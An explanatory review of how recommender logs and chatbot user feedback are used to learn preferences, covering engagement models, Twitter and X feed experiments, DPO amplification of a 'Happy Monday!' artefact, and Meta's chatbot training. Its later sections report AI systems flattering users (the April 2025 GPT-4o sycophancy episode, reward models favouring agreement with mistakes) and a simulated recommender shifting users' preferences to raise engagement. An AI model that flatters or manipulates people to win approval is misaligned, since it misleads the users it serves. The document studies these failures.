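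engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows what happens as moreishness rises, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that judged its success by session length would keep making its content more moreish until the user abruptly left.

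More engagement can also be good for users. With no moreishness, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles both the number of items watched and the utility. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If the value of an item rises by a for each unit of moreishness, then making content more moreish increases engagement for as long as the user keeps visiting, but it reduces utility when

a/(1 − q) < W/(1 − p)²

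The left side is the extra value from the items the user wanted, and the right side is the utility lost to the extra time. With a = 1 and the other figures as before, utility rises until p reaches about 0.55 and then falls.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds their interest for longer but gives less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement is close to the best policy.

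Although the researchers did not fit their theoretical model to platform data, it shows why randomization would not be enough. Random exposure could reveal which kinds of content lengthen visits, but not whether people stayed because they wanted to.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 US Twitter users, recruited through an online work platform in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant judged both sets in a mixed order, so differences between the sets can't come from different people judging them.

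For every tweet, participants rated how happy, angry, sad or anxious its author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they placed it on a scale from far left to far right and said whether its author expressed hostility towards the other side and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

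The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers typically vary.

| Participants' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | Not asked | +0.24 |
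| Reader's view of the other side | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row only partly supports the view that engagement ranking ignores what people want. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and liked them less only when they were political. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but that finding covers the whole feed and doesn't show that people spent longer on the political tweets they said they didn't want.

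The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Each answered questions about roughly 20 tweets in a row, which may have tired them. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

### Value as a hidden variable

Platforms can't survey people about every item. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) proposes a way to estimate value from behaviour instead. It treats value as a hidden yes-or-no variable that influences clicks, replies, retweets and other actions. The goal is to calculate the probability that a user valued an item, given everything the user did with it.

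Records of behaviour alone can't supply this probability, because nothing in them defines value. The researchers therefore choose one strong form of feedback as an anchor and assume they know what it implies about value. When they applied the method to Twitter notifications, they chose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

If that is right, then for notifications that users treated in a given way,

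share not valued = (share that got "See less often") / (share of unvalued ones that get it)

As an invented example, suppose users press the button on 2.8% of all the notifications they click, and on 8% of the clicked notifications they don't value. Then users didn't value 2.8/8, or 35%, of the notifications they clicked, and valued the other 65%.

The second figure must be specific to the behaviour being studied. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, so they press the button more often after a click. An analyst who used a general rate of 4% would conclude that users valued only 30% of the notifications they clicked on. When the researchers' model of Twitter data left out the link between clicking and pressing the button, it estimated a 32% chance that a user valued a clicked notification, below the 50% it assumed for notifications in general. With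 the link included, the estimate was 65%, and the estimates for replies, likes and retweets were 93%, 95% and 96%.

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Value affects whether people press the button, whatever else they have done.
- Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other behaviour.
- Once someone has pressed it, knowing whether they clicked first adds nothing about whether they valued the notification.

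Randomized data helped, but only with a further assumption. The researchers compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones an algorithm chose, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this method rough, since an algorithm optimized for clicks may raise the click rate without choosing more valuable notifications. They had no independent measure of value, so they judged the results by whether the ranking of behaviours seemed reasonable.

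Using several signals doesn't remove the need for an anchor. *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what an analyst can learn from several imperfect signals of one preference, such as purchases, ratings and a profile written by a language model. The analyst uses each signal to estimate how strongly a feature, such as a low price, contributes to the preference, then converts the estimates to a common scale. Their median is correct if more than half of them are unbiased. Otherwise, two different values of the true contribution can produce the same data. For example, if the estimates are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2 and at most one is biased, the true contribution is 0.3. If two could be biased, it might be −0.2.

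Agreement between the first two estimates doesn't show that they are correct, because they may share a bias. For example, cliffhangers could increase both clicks and viewing time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that evidence from outside the signals is needed to show that most of them are sound. When they applied the method to Amazon data, they could rarely establish even whether a feature made a preference stronger or weaker.

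### Stated interests and clicks

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the declared interests of 698 mobile news app users with what they clicked on over the first half of 2026. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their declared interests. Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because pairing each user's clicks with another user's declared interests still produced a match 62% of the time.

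Park also compared each user's declared interests with their three most-clicked categories, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.23, against 0.16 for the mismatched pairs. Among users with at least ten clicks, it was still only 0.31. Some of the gap between declared interests and clicks comes from the measure, since a user who declares nine interests can't score above 0.33.

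The mismatch doesn't reveal which list is closer to what people value. About 65% of the clicks came through the app's headline sections, where a major story can attract people who don't usually follow the subject. The app recorded that someone opened an article but not whether they read it. It also kept only the latest version of each user's declared interests, which some users may have changed after the clicks.

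Gorman and Armstrong point out that people often don't say what they really want, and that stated preferences explain behaviour poorly. They don't consider behaviour reliable either, because trivial changes in how options are presented can alter people's choices.

The Twitter audit shows what could happen if a platform relied on what people say they want. Milli and colleagues made a new top ten for each participant from the tweets that person most wanted to see more of. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but they were less partisan almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. They also contained less hostility towards the participant's own side, but about as much towards the other side as Twitter's feeds did.

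Participants may sincerely want such a feed, or they may have judged each tweet without considering the feed as a whole. The pool of about 20 tweets also gave them little choice, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of it. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show more tweets from the participant's own side.

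### Why behaviour needs an assumption about mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate people's preferences from their irrationality. As Gorman and Armstrong explain the argument, behaviour results from a person's values together with a "planner", the person's way of turning values into action, mistakes included. Specifying the values and the planner takes more information than specifying the behaviour they produce:

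H(values, planner) > H(behaviour)

where H is the amount of information needed to specify something.

In the model of the two selves, for example, engagement depends on p and q in the same way, so swapping their values doesn't change how long visits last. Suppose again that v = 3 and W = 1.

| | Reflective interest (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items watched per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
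| First user | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Second user | 0.6 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 1 |

The full distribution of session lengths would be the same for both users, so no number of recorded visits would distinguish them. Choosing the simplest explanation would not help either, because the simplest explanation of why someone watched 14 clips is that they wanted to, which is what is in doubt.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms also look at how many people choose to use them, or ask people how much time they meant to spend. The first relies on the model's assumption that the reflective self decides whether to open the app, and the second relies on people answering accurately. Gorman and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, because they concern which actions or statements express what a person really values. Some seem too obvious to mention, such as the assumption that someone red in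 the face and shouting insults is angry and not enjoying it.

Under this argument, a system may still be able to learn values, but only if someone supplies such assumptions, much as "See less often" supplied one for Twitter. More data on behaviour can't replace them, even if exposure is random.

### Recommendations that change preferences

Even if people always acted on their preferences, earlier recommendations might have shaped those preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied one reason this might happen in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a system optimized for long-term engagement can get more of it by moving people towards those preferences.

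The researchers propose that a platform estimate these changes before it launches a new recommender. It would first train a model on lists that it showed users in the past and the items they chose. The model infers how each user's preferences changed along the way and simulates how they would change under the new system. The platform would then judge the items that users chose in the simulation by three sets of preferences:

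- those the users have at that point in the simulation
- those they started with
- those they would have developed if all recommendations had been random, which the researchers call "natural" preference shifts

They tested the idea on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. One recommender sought immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to seek engagement over the whole run. A third also sought long-term engagement, but its training gave equal weight to all three sets of preferences. The table shows the total value of the items users chose.

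| Preferences used to judge the items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the three when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. Counting all three sets of preferences avoided most of the harm but reduced the value, as judged by current preferences, by about 30%. This approach worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of the users instead of the simulated users themselves.

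These figures show that the method can work, but they don't measure how much real recommenders change people. The researchers built the simulation so that the recommender would do better by manipulating users, and for the main results they assumed that they knew how preferences lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that this kind of assumption can't be derived from behaviour.

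Users' preferences in the simulation also drifted when recommendations were random, so random exposure was not neutral either. The drift was in a different direction, and preferences converged less. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations only to approximate having no recommender.

### Experiments on X's feed

Experiments on X provide evidence that feeds can change real people's attitudes. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder US users' feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's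 feeds, while control groups kept their usual feeds. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer of the posts became 2.1 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both estimates are imprecise. The researchers equate the changes to about three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it doesn't show how long the effects last.

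Neither change to the feed significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. A system that learned only from these signals could therefore miss a change in how its users felt about other people.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned US users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Among these, switching to the algorithm made people more engaged and moved their opinions in a conservative direction:

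- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

The effect on a combined measure of political opinion was 0.12 standard deviations. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects were small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks.

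Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. If so, data from a newly randomized feed would still reflect the old feed's influence. Alternatively, the two groups may have responded differently because they differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed may have been unusual.

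The algorithm had no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than deeper political identities. Piccardi and colleagues did change people's feelings about the other party, perhaps because they changed exposure to hostile posts specifically, while Gauthier and colleagues switched a whole ranking system on or off. Both experiments measured attitudes over days or weeks, so they provide little evidence about whether feeds change lasting values.

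### Which preferences should count?

Suppose one man started getting chess videos a year ago and now loves chess. Another started getting angry political clips and now despises people who vote differently. Their logs might show a similar steady rise in engagement with one subject. A system that learns their values has to treat both changes as real preferences, treat both as the result of interference, or find a way to tell them apart.

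A system that counts only current preferences respects what both men want now. Ordinary engagement measures in effect do this. But such a system gets full credit for satisfying preferences it created, as the long-term recommender did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

Counting earlier preferences removes that reward, but it treats the love of chess as damage. Carroll and colleagues call this standard very crude and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. The standard also requires a starting date, and preferences at any date already have a history. For example, three-quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using X's algorithm before the researchers first surveyed them.

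A third position is that the preferences that count are those people would endorse on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt a version of this, treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal in which people could see all available content and fully control how their preferences developed. Gorman and Armstrong give the example of someone who wants to lose their unconscious prejudices. On this view, the chess player would probably keep his new interest, and the other man might disown his contempt.

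Nobody can directly observe the preferences people would have after reflection, and a survey question about a tweet is only a rough substitute. People's feeds may also have influenced the beliefs they use when they reflect. Even then, reflection might not lead to a less divided feed. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, which would explain why it persisted when participants stated what they wanted to see.

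Carroll and colleagues combine several standards, so that a recommender has to do reasonably well by all of them. This protects against the worst results of relying on any one standard, but someone must still decide how much weight to give each.

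## What do language models learn from platform records and user feedback?

A language model writes new text rather than choosing among existing items as a recommender does, so a quirk in its training records can turn up in anything it writes. Developers have trained language models on votes from question-and-answer sites, clicks on headlines, and the hearts and thumbs-up marks that people give chatbots. These records have many of the same weaknesses as a recommender's logs, and training can magnify those weaknesses.

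### From a vote to a training signal

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then usually fine-tune it to imitate example answers. They mostly use votes, clicks and thumbs-up marks at the next stage, when the model learns which of its possible answers people prefer. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) describes two common methods for this stage.

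The first method trains a reward model to score answers by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight β discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for what this training would produce if it worked perfectly. For any two answers a and b, it implies

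new odds of a over b = old odds × e^((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

where r is the reward model's score. Suppose 52.5% of people prefer a, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.1, and β is also 0.1. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would then give a 73% of the time.

The second method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a separate reward model. It treats β × ln(new probability / old probability) as an answer's score and adjusts the language model until these scores fit the recorded preferences. In the ideal case, both methods give the same result.

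Different records enter this process in different forms:

- Developers can pair two answers to the same question and treat the one with more votes as preferred.
- They can do the same with clicks on two headlines for one story. If the site ran only one headline, they can train a model to predict its click rate.
- A thumbs-up mark usually concerns a single answer, so the reward model predicts the probability that an answer will get one.

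### "Happy Monday!"

On Academia Stack Exchange, people ask and answer questions about university life, and readers vote on the posts. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues used votes from this kind of site in one step of training a language model, then trained it on human judgements. Loghmani examined the effect of leaving out the human judgements.

Answers posted on Mondays have higher average scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions follow the same weekly pattern, and their scores rise and fall with the number of views. The weekday effect probably comes from more people visiting the site early in the week, not from an algorithm that matches answers to receptive readers. Loghmani could not check this directly because the site doesn't publish view counts for individual answers.

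To make the effect visible, Loghmani added "Happy Monday!", a greeting unrelated to an answer's quality, to the start of every answer posted on a Monday. Loghmani then trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to imitate answers, and then used DPO to train it to prefer higher-scoring ones. The table shows how often two words appeared in the model's answers to 3,000 new questions, averaged over repeated runs.

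| Model | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised training | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After preference training | 21.2% | 11.8% |

The first increase was ordinary imitation, since about one in seven answers in the data began with the greeting. The second was an error, because the model then produced "Happy" more often than the word appeared in its examples.

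The votes favoured Monday only slightly. Among training pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer scored higher in 958 (52%) and lower in 887 (48%). This split corresponds to a score difference of about 0.08. Loghmani set β at 0.1, so under the formula for ideal training, the odds of the greeting are multiplied by about 2.2, which would raise its rate from 13.7% to about 25%. The calculation is rough because it ignores every other difference between the answers, but the result is close to the observed 21.2%.

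Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 958 to 887 about one time in ten. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training amplifies a slight tilt than that weekly traffic caused the tilt in these pairs. Counting words is also an imperfect way to detect the greeting, since at least 9% of the final model's answers contained "Happy" without "Monday".

An analyst would easily notice an artificial greeting, but other confounders can be harder to spot. Loghmani imagines a model that writes titles for Airbnb listings and learns from past bookings. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because they are cheap, and the model might then use the word for a luxury riverside house.

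### Headlines with and without experiments

Loghmani's second experiment measured how much a model can learn from records that lack a comparison. The website Upworthy had tested its headlines by showing different ones to randomly chosen visitors. Loghmani used 17,682 tests in which only the headline varied.

Loghmani trained one model on 24,842 pairs of headlines with significantly different click rates. To imitate a company that had never run an experiment, Loghmani then kept only one randomly chosen headline from each experiment in the training data and trained a second model to predict its click rate. Both models were scored on unseen pairs by AUC, the chance that a model ranks the better headline first, which is 0.5 for guessing.

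The model trained on experiments reached 0.82, and the one trained on single headlines reached 0.74. A model can therefore learn a good deal from historical records about which headlines attract clicks. All the test pairs had a clear winner, so both figures would probably be lower for pairs without one.

A single click rate reflects the appeal of the headline, the appeal of the story and the month's audience. Upworthy's average click rate varied by month, in almost the same way across separate samples of its headlines. Comparing two headlines within a test helps separate the headline's appeal from these other influences, because both are shown with the same story to readers from the same period.

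However, the gap of 0.08 does not isolate what randomization adds, because the single-headline model was trained on only about 26% as many headlines and on a different task. The gap did persist across models of different sizes.

Loghmani's usual method of tuning a model also gave a poor setting when applied to the single-headline records. Developers often limit how closely a model fits its training data, and choose the limit that gives the best predictions on other records of the same kind. Here the chosen limit was too weak. With a stricter limit, the model predicted past click rates less accurately but ranked headlines better, and its predictions followed the monthly ups and downs less closely. A company that had run no experiments couldn't have discovered this from its click records. Loghmani also proposes a correction, DeconfoundLM, which subtracts the estimated effect of recorded confounders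 before training.

### Hearts from chatbot users

A chatbot's users also choose which answers to react to. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on users' heart reactions to messages from Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

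The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether each would get a heart. A message without a heart counted as a negative example, although the user might have liked it and not bothered to react. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

The researchers then trained three chatbots with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3). In a live test, the chatbot with a hearts weight of 0.1 got 9.7% more hearts than the one with a weight of 0, and the one with a weight of 0.3 got 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became more "bubbly". With too much weight on hearts, it began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

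The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score. *WildReward* (2026) reports a similar problem in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. The paper's reward model learns from users' follow-up messages, and the training process checks whether a refusal was justified before counting a user's complaint against the refusal.

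Users' follow-up messages contain more information than a heart reaction, but using them in training doesn't always improve a model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether a model benefits from the content of users' feedback, such as a request for clarification, and not only from whether the feedback was positive. The content helped on a benchmark of short questions, but not on one with longer and more complex questions.

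### Chatbots trained on earlier chatbots' conversations

Companies can repeat this training each time they release a new version, which creates a feedback loop. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, each cycle worked roughly as follows:

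1. Meta released a version and recorded its conversations with users.
2. Software removed private and unsafe material and selected a varied sample. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations.
3. Trained annotators compared alternative replies, and a reward model learned from their choices.
4. Other models learned to predict users' own behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation.
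5. Meta used these models to train the next version, then compared it with the current one in a week-long A/B test.

The annotators' choices were the main source of reward. Nie and colleagues concluded that the models of users' behaviour were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, and gave it to the final answer. The reward model therefore favoured long answers over questions.
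- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, good wishes and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative feedback differed between tasks, for example between romantic role-play and making images. A reward model could predict feedback by recognizing the task, without judging the reply.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affected the predictions too much, compared with the quality of the latest reply.

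In the end, Meta used predictions of thumbs-up marks and continued conversation only as extra scores for choosing example replies to train on.

Even a reward model trained on annotators' choices could favor a language model version that reduced engagement. To check each new version, Nie and colleagues counted how often the reward model scored the new version's replies above the previous version's. On conversations from users, successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7%, but in the live test it reduced engagement depth, the average amount of activity per active user, by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the product, hardly changed.

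Version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons on conversations from Meta's internal testers. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed it towards kinds of replies that the reward model had too little information about. This resembles the lack of overlap in a recommender's log, because the reward model had to score replies unlike those people had judged. Meta then tried to keep the win rate below 65%, and versions 13 to 15 increased engagement again. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, but version 11 had raised engagement depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone don't explain the failure.

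A chatbot's habits could also pass from one version to the next through the recorded conversations. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so using them could not raise the chatbot's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, probably because the chatbot imitated the earlier replies in each conversation.

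Recent conversations were still useful for training. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from conversations with older versions. The copy trained on the more recent prompts had 10.6% greater engagement depth. These tests measured engagement, not whether users were better off.

### If every user rated every answer

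Feedback on chatbots can mislead in two ways. First, the answers that people rate, and the moments when they rate them, are not typical. Second, people sometimes approve of answers that don't serve them well, so rewarding approval can reward those answers. Having every user rate every answer would fix only the first problem.

Suppose 1,000 people show a chatbot a weak business plan and get an honest answer, while another 1,000 similar people get a flattering one. Suppose the second group is also more likely to rate the answer, perhaps because the conversation was friendly.

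| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| People who would approve if asked | 600 | 700 |
| Share of those who leave a thumbs-up | 1% | 3% |
| Thumbs-up marks in the log | 6 | 21 |

In the log, the flattering answer looks three and a half times as popular as the honest one. If everyone were asked, people would still prefer the flattering answer, but only by 7 to 6. If the honest answer is the one that helps people, correcting for selection can't show that.

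The Monday effect comes from selection, because it would vanish if the same people voted on every answer. Nie and colleagues found four problems with user signals, which also come largely from selection. They compare the thumbs-up at friendly endings to ChatGPT's sycophancy, but a chatbot could learn to flatter people from the timing alone, because flattery occurs at the points in a conversation where people tend to give a thumbs-up, even if nobody likes the flattery.

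Low ratings for correct refusals are mostly a problem of rewarding approval, because someone who wanted help with a dangerous request would probably still disapprove of the refusal if everyone had to give a rating. Hearts for warm farewells could reflect both this problem and the bias from voluntary feedback. The live test by Han and colleagues can't separate the two because it counted only reactions people chose to give.

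### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users when it should not. The best-known case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on April 28.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened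 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI described this as an early assessment. The update had also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI did not report a test that removed only the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite explanation in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that teams at OpenAI found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

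Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The thumbs signal added in the April update therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users. These users preferred its answers and, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to return each day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well. An A/B test removes one kind of selection, since chance decides who gets which version. But OpenAI's test could not show that users were responding well to something harmful, because it measured only their preferences and use. The complaints after the release also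 came from a selected group, the most vocal users.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Preference training does not always make a model more sycophantic. The effect depends on how the reward model scores answers that agree with a user's mistake compared with answers that correct it. The result from Shapira and colleagues can be written as

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (m for agreeing answers / m for correcting answers)

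where m is the average of e^(r/β) over all the answers of that kind that the original model might give. When training pressure is weak, the kind of answer with the higher average score becomes more common. Strong pressure gives extra influence to the very highest scores.

For example, suppose β is 1 and every correcting answer scores 1. Suppose also that nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest, which are unusually charming, score 4. Correcting answers have a higher average score (1 versus 0.4), but m is about 6.4 for agreeing answers and 2.7 for correcting ones, so training more than doubles the odds of agreement.

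Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers per question, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. This supports the theory, but the 30% to 40% figure comes from questions designed to invite agreement, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in everyday use.

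Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's scores back to the people who supplied the preferences. They suggest that an answer that agrees with a mistaken belief in the question may have a particular advantage when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may hold the belief. The person who gives a thumbs-up is almost always the one who wrote the question, but the researchers have not tested the idea.

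In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias toward agreement in three collections of human preferences. They stress that agreement is sycophantic only when the user's claim doesn't warrant it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

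| Collection | Who chose between the answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that people generally reward flattery. The large gap for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' idea about people who judge answers to their own questions, as the site's visitors do. But the collections also differ in their topics, instructions and raters, so comparing them doesn't test that idea.

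A weak average preference can still have a strong effect on a chatbot, because training can amplify a small tilt, as it did with the Monday greeting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three collections, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce.

The researchers trained a small model on scores from another language model, which used written criteria instead of human ratings. The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the criteria emphasized values such as supportiveness, and in 36.9% when paired criteria emphasized the opposite. The researchers had selected 20 values likely to produce this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Replacing users' ratings with an automated judge can therefore remove the selection bias in who gives feedback but still reward approval.

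The study's largest effect came from placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, without further training. Across 14 existing models, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra text was not the cause. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were written to elicit agreement, so real users may see smaller effects. OpenAI had also found in 2025 that memory sometimes worsened ChatGPT's sycophancy, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

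## Can feedback on chatbots be corrected for who gives it and when?

A recommender selects which items each person sees, so most corrections for its logs deal with exposure. Chatbot users normally see the answers they ask for, so the missing data are their reactions. The developer still shapes the data, because the current model writes the answers that people judge, but users decide whether to copy an answer, press a feedback button or do nothing.

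Correcting for who gives feedback is harder than correcting for which items a platform shows. A platform can log the probability of showing an item, and can set it by randomizing. Since nobody sets the probability that a satisfied user will press thumbs-up, an analyst has to infer it from the same feedback that needs correcting, or find it elsewhere.

### Subtracting a recorded confounder

Sometimes the log includes the confounder, such as the weekday in the Monday experiment or the month in the Upworthy data. DeconfoundLM, the correction that Loghmani proposes, treats each recorded result as a sum:

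result = effect of the text + effect of the confounder + noise

The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the confounder changes the result.
2. Subtract that amount from every record.
3. Train a reward model on what remains, and use it to train the language model.

Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM in a simulation, because real records don't show how much of a pattern is confounding. Upworthy's click rates, for example, may have changed from month to month partly because new editors wrote better headlines. The simulation used sports stories from a Microsoft news dataset, and the aim was to write headlines with a positive sentiment, as rated by software. Each headline in the training data received an artificial score:

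score = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity of the team + noise

In the harder version, which Loghmani calls entangled, sad news also drew a larger audience:

popularity = region − 10.5 × sentiment + noise

Region is 1 for a West Coast team, 2 for a central team and 3 for an East Coast team. Substituting the second formula into the first gives sentiment a total weight of 1 − 1.05, or −0.05. Cheerful headlines therefore score slightly lower in the log, although cheerfulness itself raises the score. The table shows two invented headlines about West Coast teams and leaves out the noise.

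| Headline | Sentiment | Popularity | Score in the log | Score after subtracting 0.1 × popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.9 | −8.45 | 0.055 | 0.9 |
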